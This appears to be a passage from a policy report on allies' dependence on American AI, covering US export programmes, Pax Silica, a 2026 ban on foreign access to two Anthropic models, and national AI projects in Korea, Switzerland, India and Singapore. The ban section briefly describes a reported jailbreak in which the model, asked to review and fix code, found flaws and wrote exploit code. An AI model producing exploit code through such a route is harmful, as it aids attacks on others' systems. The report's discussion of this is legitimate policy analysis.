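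Approved consortia get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of their export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders, but approval does not guarantee them a licence, a loan or a customer. The order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance among the available tools. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* includes the Export-Import Bank among the agencies involved. Washington used the bank's loan for a South Korean reactor as leverage in 1975, and an ally that finances its data centres this way could face similar pressure.

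### Thirty-three approved packages

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). A Commerce Department official said this was three times the expected number, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), and officials warned that they had too few staff for the work. The department named its first 33 packages on 16 November, about two months after the latest date its timetable implied.

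Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes one of them. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Salesforce, a business software company, offers its own cloud, data tools and models, along with other developers' models. American diplomats will present this and the other packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". Consortia could qualify without a buyer, so approval does not imply a sale, and there is no public sign yet that any of the 33 has delivered a package. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal covering only part of the stack, which would suit an ally that wants American chips but prefers its own models.

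Winter-Levy and Tawil warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. An ally gains from the programme only if it gets chips sooner, borrows more cheaply or buys something no company would otherwise have sold it.

### How Pax Silica grew

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, called it an "economic security coalition" in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He divided the work into recruiting members, agreeing on policies and carrying out projects, with working groups based on what each country does well.

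Counts of the founding members vary. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, lists seven: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* names nine, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven. Seven is probably right. Elcano's list, for example, includes the UAE, but Helberg's remarks show that it and Qatar joined later.

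The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties that week, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the State Department's list had ten new countries. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories. Another 2026 text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories, and MLex describes it as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation of AI.

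The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes a plan to get AI goods through customs faster by approving shipments in advance and verifying their cargo. In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in these goods, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

Public funding is small so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million cargo project in Panama, and questions how the United States will pay for them. Split equally among 25 signatories, the fund would give each $10 million.

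Local construction can also meet resistance. According to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026), tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten countries, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration treats economic security as a foundation of national security and commits the signatories to protect sensitive technology together. Its definitions are broad. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which draws on the State Department's statement, sensitive technology includes software, materials, know-how and the means of production, and critical infrastructure includes ports, power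 systems and digital platforms.

The signatories plan five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure hubs for investment and supply
- the security and resilience of technology

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. It also contains no common list of technologies to control. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

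### Which promises are binding

The joint texts are political statements, while the binding rules are American.

| Text | Who adopted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 7 countries in December 2025, 25 signatories by August 2026 | Political statement |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 countries by August 2026 | Statement of policy |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 countries in November 2026 | Political cooperation |
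| Executive Order 14320 | United States, July 2025 | Directs American agencies |
| Rule on remote access to chips | United States, November 2026 | Binds chip exporters |

The executive order directs American agencies to support exports, but it gives no one a right to sue if they fail to. The support also depends on Congress funding it. A later president could revoke the order, as they could the promise to defend Qatar.

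The joint declaration did little to restrain Washington's treatment of Singapore. Singapore signed it in San Francisco on 15 November, and four days later the Commerce Department was due to publish the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, because the department sees a higher risk that smugglers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The department may also impose import restrictions or tougher licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. It may have good reasons to worry about smuggling through Singapore, but the rule still gives a founding member of Pax Silica worse terms than American companies operating there.

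### What the buyer gets and what the seller keeps

An ally that buys a package gets to use the models, and most of AI's economic value comes from using them. It may also get construction work and jobs for local firms that install and maintain the system. But the call for proposals requires every consortium to explain how its package serves American interests and makes local partners and workforce training optional, so an ally that wants local work will have to bargain for it.

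Cheap loans would offset little of what an ally loses by forgoing frontier AI development. Suppose an ally with an annual income of $2.5 trillion buys a $10 billion package, and an American loan cuts its interest rate by one percentage point. The ally saves $100 million a year while the full loan is outstanding. If forgoing development cost it 1% of its income, it would lose $25 billion a year, 250 times as much. To cover that loss with loans at the same discount, the United States would have to lend it $2.5 trillion, equal to its annual income.

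American companies would usually keep the profits from the model, since American owners must hold most of the company behind it. The 51% hardware rule affects larger profits. Taiwan makes most advanced chips and South Korea makes much of the memory, but the rule counts value from American manufacturing. Suppliers therefore have a reason to move some of this work to the United States, which would reduce allies' income. Other countries can still supply up to 49% of the hardware's value, and the Commerce Department can make exceptions.

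American companies also control updates to their own models. They can stop serving a model that runs on their computers, while Washington can refuse licences for the next generation of chips. How much an ally would lose depends on who owns the data centre and whether the ally has a copy of the model. The executive order requires consortia to explain who will build, own and operate the equipment, but it doesn't specify who that must be. An ally could insist on owning the data centre and running an open-weight model there, which would keep working after a dispute with the United States.

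### Would a withdrawal hurt both sides?

Supporters of integration think mutual dependence can protect an ally when formal promises are weak. In AI Frontiers, Leicht advises middle powers to embed themselves so deeply in a superpower's supply chains or alliances that cutting them off would do the superpower too much harm. Leicht adds that they should show they can guard model weights and enforce export controls. Helberg argues that no country, including the United States, can secure the whole chip supply chain alone, because chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries.

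This works best for countries that supply something irreplaceable. If the United States cut off the Netherlands, it would risk losing the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Most members have no comparable product, so their position is closer to Turkey's. By the Pentagon's estimates, removing Turkey from the F-35 programme cost Turkish industry at least fifteen times as much as it cost the United States.

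The two sides' measures would also take effect at different speeds. An American company can switch off a hosted model in minutes. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, factories would keep using the ones they had, so the shortage would develop over months or years. Refusing to service machines already in use would work faster. But a government whose hospitals and offices had just lost their AI might have to settle the dispute before its own pressure had much effect.

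Critics in Europe and China therefore see the dependence as mostly one-way. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, cites a Euronews report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao's newspaper, the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, also quotes Ding Chun of Fudan University, who warns that Europe may have to buy more American products and lose some of its industrial capacity. China has an interest in dividing the allies, but 凤凰网 reports that some EU governments also fear Washington's broad rules could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy. India signed the November declaration, yet Just Security describes the country as hedging against heavy reliance on American technology.

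European countries could bargain better if they acted together, because Washington would then risk losing access to Dutch chipmaking machines if it threatened any one of them. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its position. Joining Pax Silica as a bloc doesn't solve that problem unless the members also agree in advance to respond jointly if Washington cuts one of them off.

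### Allies as co-producers

Bosticco (2026) makes an American case for giving allies more equal terms in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 20 October 2026. Bosticco describes Europe as both a vast market for American technology and a co-producer of it. To outcompete China, Bosticco argues, the United States must give allies a stake in building the technology instead of exploiting their dependence. On this view, Washington has a self-interested reason to keep offering allies better terms.

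The export programme allows some co-production. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models or the largest share of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in packages for its own country. British companies earn most of their F-35 income from aircraft that other countries buy, whereas a national champion in AI could not lead sales abroad. It could still supply part of another consortium's hardware, or perhaps an open-weight model, to a third country.

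In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, Omaar (2025) recommended including allies as partners to extend the reach of American exports. Omaar also urged the Commerce Department to promote openness and competition as an alternative to AI sovereignty, the aim of controlling AI without needing another state's permission. This alternative is most attractive to allies whose companies can compete in the programme, and less attractive if those companies can take a leading role only in their home markets.

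### Why neither scheme pays for restraint

The United States does not ask buyers to forgo developing frontier AI in either the executive order or the call for proposals, and the published accounts of the Pax Silica declarations mention no such promise. The national champion rule even allows an ally's own models into a package. Signatories to the AI Opportunity Statement commit to pro-growth policies, and the first two Pax Silica working groups are meant to encourage innovation and the use of AI. The United States mainly wants its partners to buy American technology, protect it from rivals and depend less on China.

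The schemes may still discourage allies from developing their own AI. A government that can buy a complete system has less reason to pay for its own. The November chip rule also requires a Singaporean company to get a licence for chips that an American company in Singapore can import without one. If so, an ally loses some of the economic gains of developing AI without having agreed to restraint or received anything in return.

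In the inequality from the first section, a side payment S counts only if the ally would lose it by refusing the deal. The export programme already offers its packages to countries that promise nothing, so the packages add nothing to S. The United States could change this by reserving the best models, licences or loans for allies that forgo development, but it would risk losing customers to Chinese suppliers, which the programme is meant to prevent.

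In the export programme, the Commerce Department gives more weight to proposals for markets where American support could persuade a buyer to choose American technology over Chinese. A country that might buy from China therefore has a stronger claim to help than a loyal ally that would never consider it. A protector that wanted to reward restraint would have to do the reverse and give its best terms to the allies it was least likely to lose.

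## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the best American models, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. At the time, the American AI export programme was still taking applications for its first round. The ban covered America's closest allies as well as its adversaries. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. Access began to return on 1 July.

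### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and released it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic released it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

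On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told American officials that its researchers had found a way to bypass a model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

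Anthropic refused, and at 5:21 that afternoon it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

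| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts both models down worldwide |
| 15 June | Allies raise access for "trusted partners" with Lutnick at the G7 summit |
| 26 June | Washington lets more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Washington lifts the controls on both models |
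| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1, to American organisations only |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants new models kept from British testers until American officials have reviewed them |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has dropped the request |

### The security case and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that this fear had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it finds no precedent for a licence rule that covers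 every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department relied partly on a 2018 power over emerging technologies that it had never used. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in three published opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

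Anthropic objected mainly that the jailbreak was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

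Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be transparent and set out in law. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order took good tools away from people who defend computer systems while Chinese models were only months behind.

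The evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point. Anthropic is an interested party, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, also thought the government overreacted. However, officials had only about a day to judge the report, and they were right to worry about who could access a model as capable as Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

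The settlement gave Washington both a fix and further commitments from Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to search for security weaknesses itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes giving American officials early access to important new models and computing power for their tests.

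### What the allies lost

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend after the directive lobbying the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. That claim rests on a single anonymous source, but a New York Post report, reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), quotes an official who called an exemption for any ally "completely illogical". The official had a point if the danger lay in the model's safeguards, because a jailbreak works equally well in any country.

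The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work. This integration must have been limited, because the model had been on sale for only three days. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes a more cautious description from Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, who said British hospitals had been "piloting it". Key (2026) warned in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that frequent bans would leave British technology companies a step behind their American rivals. The Fable 5 suspension did not have this effect, because American companies lost access too.

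Mythos was a more serious loss. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* cites a company statement that selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers, had received access to scan their own systems for flaws. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access without notice. Elsewhere, however, it describes ENISA as still negotiating. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of talks, and that the EU lost it days later. On either account, a European agency had reached or nearly reached terms with Anthropic and then had to start again with the US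 government.

At the G7 summit in France, representatives of several countries asked Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. A diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies. On 26 June, Lutnick used the same phrase in a letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). But all of these partners were American companies and agencies. The permission covered their foreign employees, so for a few days a British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 while British government engineers could not.

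The allies' lobbying probably did little to end the ban. British newspapers had reported that any relaxation would apply worldwide, and Fable 5 did return to all countries at once. When the controls ended, however, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over access for foreign ones.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), a preview of the meeting, reported that European allies wanted access to the models best at cyber operations and were also building their own defence AI. It said the subject would barely come up officially. NATO's promise of defence did not give these allies a right to use an American company's software.

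Several politicians concluded that their countries should depend less on American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, was milder, saying in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to diversify. The ban strengthened the case for new national AI spending, though the EU and Canada had published plans for more technological independence before it began.

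### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, but Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

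The American government was at least partly responsible. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when the British institute had tested Fable 5 before its release.

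A head start is useful to a government that expects a new model to expose flaws in its networks. But the British tests also help the United States, because a developer can fix the weaknesses they reveal before the model reaches American users. Delaying the tests may therefore leave both countries less safe.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed course and would again let American developers share unreleased models with the institute. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, repeats the Telegraph's account. Britain did better with this request than it had in June, perhaps because it sought access for one trusted government laboratory rather than a whole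 country.

### How a protector can become an economic coercer

A country that relies on its protector for AI as well as defence gives that protector a second means of applying pressure. Political scientists use the term "weaponised interdependence" for a state using its control of a hub in an international network to cut others off or to spy on what passes through. Hosted AI models are easy to use this way because customers worldwide send their requests to computers run by a few American companies, and the American government can give those companies orders.

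A related danger is what economists call the hold-up problem. When one side makes an investment that is worth much more if a relationship continues, the other side can then demand better terms. Suppose a country spends $10 billion adapting its hospitals and offices to a foreign model. Each year the model brings $3 billion in benefits and costs $1 billion in fees, so the country expects to get back $20 billion over ten years.

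Once the country has spent the money, its best alternative is to switch to another model, which would bring only $0.5 billion a year after fees. The supplier or its government can therefore demand up to $1.5 billion more each year, in money or policy changes, before switching becomes the better option. If they demand all of it, the country gets back only $5 billion of its $10 billion. A government that expects this will adopt less AI, or none, and lose some of the growth that access was supposed to provide.

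A security bargain makes both dangers worse. An ally that needs protection will hesitate to retaliate against its protector in a trade dispute. If it has also agreed not to develop frontier AI, it has no model of its own to fall back on, so the protector can charge it more.

The United States has used such pressure on allies before. In the 1970s it threatened to withhold a reactor loan from South Korea, and in 2019 it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. Both times it had already told the ally what it wanted.

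### Which kind of denial was it?

A protector might withhold technology because it fears misuse, because the ally is caught up in a domestic quarrel, or because it wants a concession. A customer that loses access may not be able to tell which reason applies, but each calls for different precautions. Better security or joint vetting might satisfy a protector worried about misuse, but would not help against one that wanted lower tariffs on its exports.

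The June directive was at least partly a security measure. Officials acted within a day of hearing from Amazon and lifted the controls after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI, a rival company, released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. This makes it less likely that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic.

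Domestic politics still affected how the government responded. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug*, it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, responded to the June shutdown by posting that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the eventual settlement as a fragile truce. The two sides might have settled the matter informally if they had trusted each other.

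Allies probably suffered because officials used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain. The officials first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. When it refused, they turned to export controls, which one of them described to Politico as "a last resort". An attempt to stop a product launch therefore became a ban on foreign access. Anthropic then shut the models down worldwide, as the officials had originally asked.

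There is little evidence that Washington sought concessions from its allies. None of the published accounts reports a demand on Britain or the EU, and a government has to name a concession to get it. Refusing Britain outright was also a poor way to bargain, since it left Starmer with nothing to offer. The United States did obtain concessions from Anthropic, so the episode fits coercion of a company much better than of a country.

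The autumn dispute supports the same conclusion. Washington gave a security reason for its request, and Britain made no visible concession in return for the reversal. Narayan was preparing a speech saying that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, had promised to seek common international safety standards. Trump preferred to let American developers largely regulate themselves. If Washington had wanted Britain to drop those plans, it gave up its leverage too early. The two governments may have agreed on something in private, but their public positions did not move closer.

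An ally should take only limited comfort from this. American officials now know that they can shut off a model worldwide in an evening, and that allied leaders will call the White House when they do. A later administration could use the same power to back a demand.

### Substitutes and the cost of losing access

A country that loses one supplier usually has alternatives. Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, argues that people underestimate how many substitutes exist. A country can buy a similar product, make the same thing another way, go back to older technology or, at great expense, rebuild the industry at home. Allas cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that now comes from only a few countries.

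Anthropic's other models stayed available during the June suspension, so customers who lost Fable 5 could return to Opus 4.8, the older model that most of them had been using days before. GPT-5.5 was also on sale. If Fable 5's advantage over these models was worth 0.1% of national income a year to an ally with an income of $2.5 trillion, losing it for 19 days would have cost that ally about $130 million, a small sum for a country of that size. Washington also has a commercial reason not to suspend access often, because its export programme depends on foreign buyers trusting American supply.

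But most of the good substitutes were also American, so switching to one would not protect a customer from the American government. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. Of the models that Anthropic compared with Fable 5, only Kimi K2.7 came from outside the United States. It is Chinese, and an ally that turned to it in a crisis might anger the United States while seeking American help.

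A country also cannot stockpile the answers of a model that runs on someone else's computers, whereas it can often store the physical goods in Allas's examples, such as fertiliser and spare parts for military aircraft. The nearest equivalent is an open-weight model that the country has already downloaded, though it gradually falls behind the frontier.

An older model would be good enough for most uses for months or years, but cyber defenders need models as good as their attackers'. Narayan said during the ban that countries were also using the most capable models in drones and counter-drone systems. A protector that cuts off such models weakens the defences of the countries it protects, and its own forces might later have to compensate.

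Allas treats sovereignty as a kind of insurance, which is worth buying if the expected loss exceeds the premium and may bring skills and bargaining power even if the feared event never happens. The first section's inequality gives a rough estimate of the expected loss. If losing AI altogether would eventually cost an ally 5% of its income, each ten-point fall in *a*, the chance that access lasts, adds 0.5% of income to the yearly compensation it should ask for. For the ally with an income of $2.5 trillion, that is $12.5 billion a year, nearly a hundred times what the interruption cost in the example. Members of Leicht's proposed allied laboratory would also spend about 0.5% of their output on it each year.

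The ban lasted less than three weeks and left most models available, so a ten-point fall may be an overreaction. But before June 2026, an ally could have assumed that its alliance with the United States would protect its access to American AI, and Britain lost access to two models despite being an ally.

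## National AI programmes built for language, culture and control of data

Well before the June 2026 cut-off, many governments had started programmes for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state controls for itself. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine governments' efforts, including those of India, Singapore and the UAE.

Besides security and growth, governments want models that work well in the national language, some control over the values and history those models convey, and legal control over the data of citizens and the state. Military guarantees and payments do not directly provide any of these.

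A language model learns from text, and there is far more text in English than in Tamil or Romansh. A model trained on little text in a language usually writes it less well and has less information about the places where people speak it. Using the model in that language may also cost more, because providers charge by the token and a sentence in a smaller language often takes more tokens than the same sentence in English.

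Developers influence the opinions in a model's answers by choosing its training text and then rewarding some answers over others. In February 2025 South Korea's intelligence service reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek described kimchi as Korean when asked in Korean and as Chinese when asked in Chinese. A government that plans to use AI in schools has good reason to care about such answers, but the same concern could be used to justify censoring critics.

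### How American law reaches data abroad

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not apply abroad. Congress reversed this in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. A provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

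Investigators still need legal authority, usually a judge's warrant for the contents of messages. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia do. A separate surveillance law lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American providers without individual warrants.

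A ministry that hires an American cloud company gains little legal protection by choosing a data centre in its own capital. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, although he said this had never happened.

Encryption protects stored files if only the customer holds the key, because the provider can then hand over only scrambled data. It helps less with AI, since a hosted model normally has to work on readable text. The surest protection is to run a downloaded model on computers that a local operator controls, outside American jurisdiction. The model can be American or Chinese, because the protection depends on who runs it.

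### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. The target is at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams that August and planned to eliminate one every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

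Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* explains that teams competing to build the model had to design and pre-train their entries in South Korea. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that two teams were eliminated in the first round. One of them, led by Naver Cloud, had used a component from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and officials ruled that its entry was not independent enough.

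The ministry judged four models in August 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that all four scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability. Motif 3, from a start-up, scored 47, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. The ministry still eliminated it because it did less well on usability, and experts and users controlled 60 of the 100 points.

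Each of the three remaining teams was to get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of the year. Renting them would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). But Money Today (2026) reported on the day of the results that the ministry was already considering a major restructuring because it thought the gap with frontier models was still large.

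In October the South Korean government announced a separate frontier project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and that companies would have to match its investment. The original contest would continue, with more emphasis on industry-specific models. On 2 December parliament passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won to start work on a top-tier model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026).

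South Korea is spending heavily for a national programme, but Leicht's plan for a competitive allied laboratory needs about three million chips, 300 times as many as South Korea's programme. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung says the goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is more realistic than matching the best American ones.

### Switzerland, India and Singapore

Switzerland's Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", says Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on the publicly owned Alps supercomputer, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The federal universities' governing board has given the wider Swiss AI Initiative about 20 million francs for 2025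 to 2028, plus time on Alps.

Apertus's developers published its training data, code and weights, so outsiders can check what the model learned from. Hack Apertus, which organises events for people building on the model, says the training text covers more than 1,800 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. The Swiss AI Initiative says the team removed personal data and respected websites' requests to stay out of the training set. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better than the earlier version and can also work with images.

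The Swiss model Apertus has had mixed results. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the*, counts four million downloads and at least 70 deployments but finds that weaknesses on important tasks still make it uncompetitive. The canton of Ticino uses a version of it for translation. But in August 2026, ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot about public services in Zurich, was running on a small OpenAI model. Liip, the web agency that built the chatbot, tested Apertus 1.5 as an alternative that month.

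India approved its national AI mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion), the largest share of which goes to computing power. By late 2025 the mission offered start-ups and universities more than 38,000 chips at subsidised rates of under a dollar an hour. It also gave the start-up Sarvam access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips to build a model for India's languages. In early 2026 Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch to handle the 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

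Singapore has relied more on adapting existing models. In December 2023 it committed S$70 million (about US$52 million) to language models for South-East Asia. AI Singapore, a national research programme, had trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch. The larger one took about three weeks on 256 Nvidia chips. The programme later switched to adapting open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Ibrahim reports that it has also adapted Apertus, another country's public model.

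### Can national models beat frontier models in their own languages?

Frontier models are already very good in languages with many speakers. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in August 2025 on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages, the model scored about 90% in Korean, Hindi and Indonesian, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. Results across the industry were less even. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) put the same difficult questions to 36 models in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between widely used languages and those with little training text.

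National developers have done best by starting from somebody else's model. In July 2025 SK Telecom released A.X 4.0, which it built by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on large amounts of Korean text. In the company's own tests, A.X 4.0 scored 78.3 on a Korean exam benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 72.5, and 83.5 on a test of Korean language and culture, where GPT-4o scored 80.2. It also needed about a third fewer tokens than GPT-4o for the same Korean text. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, so these results are evidence that adaptation works, but they don't show that adapted models beat the latest frontier models.

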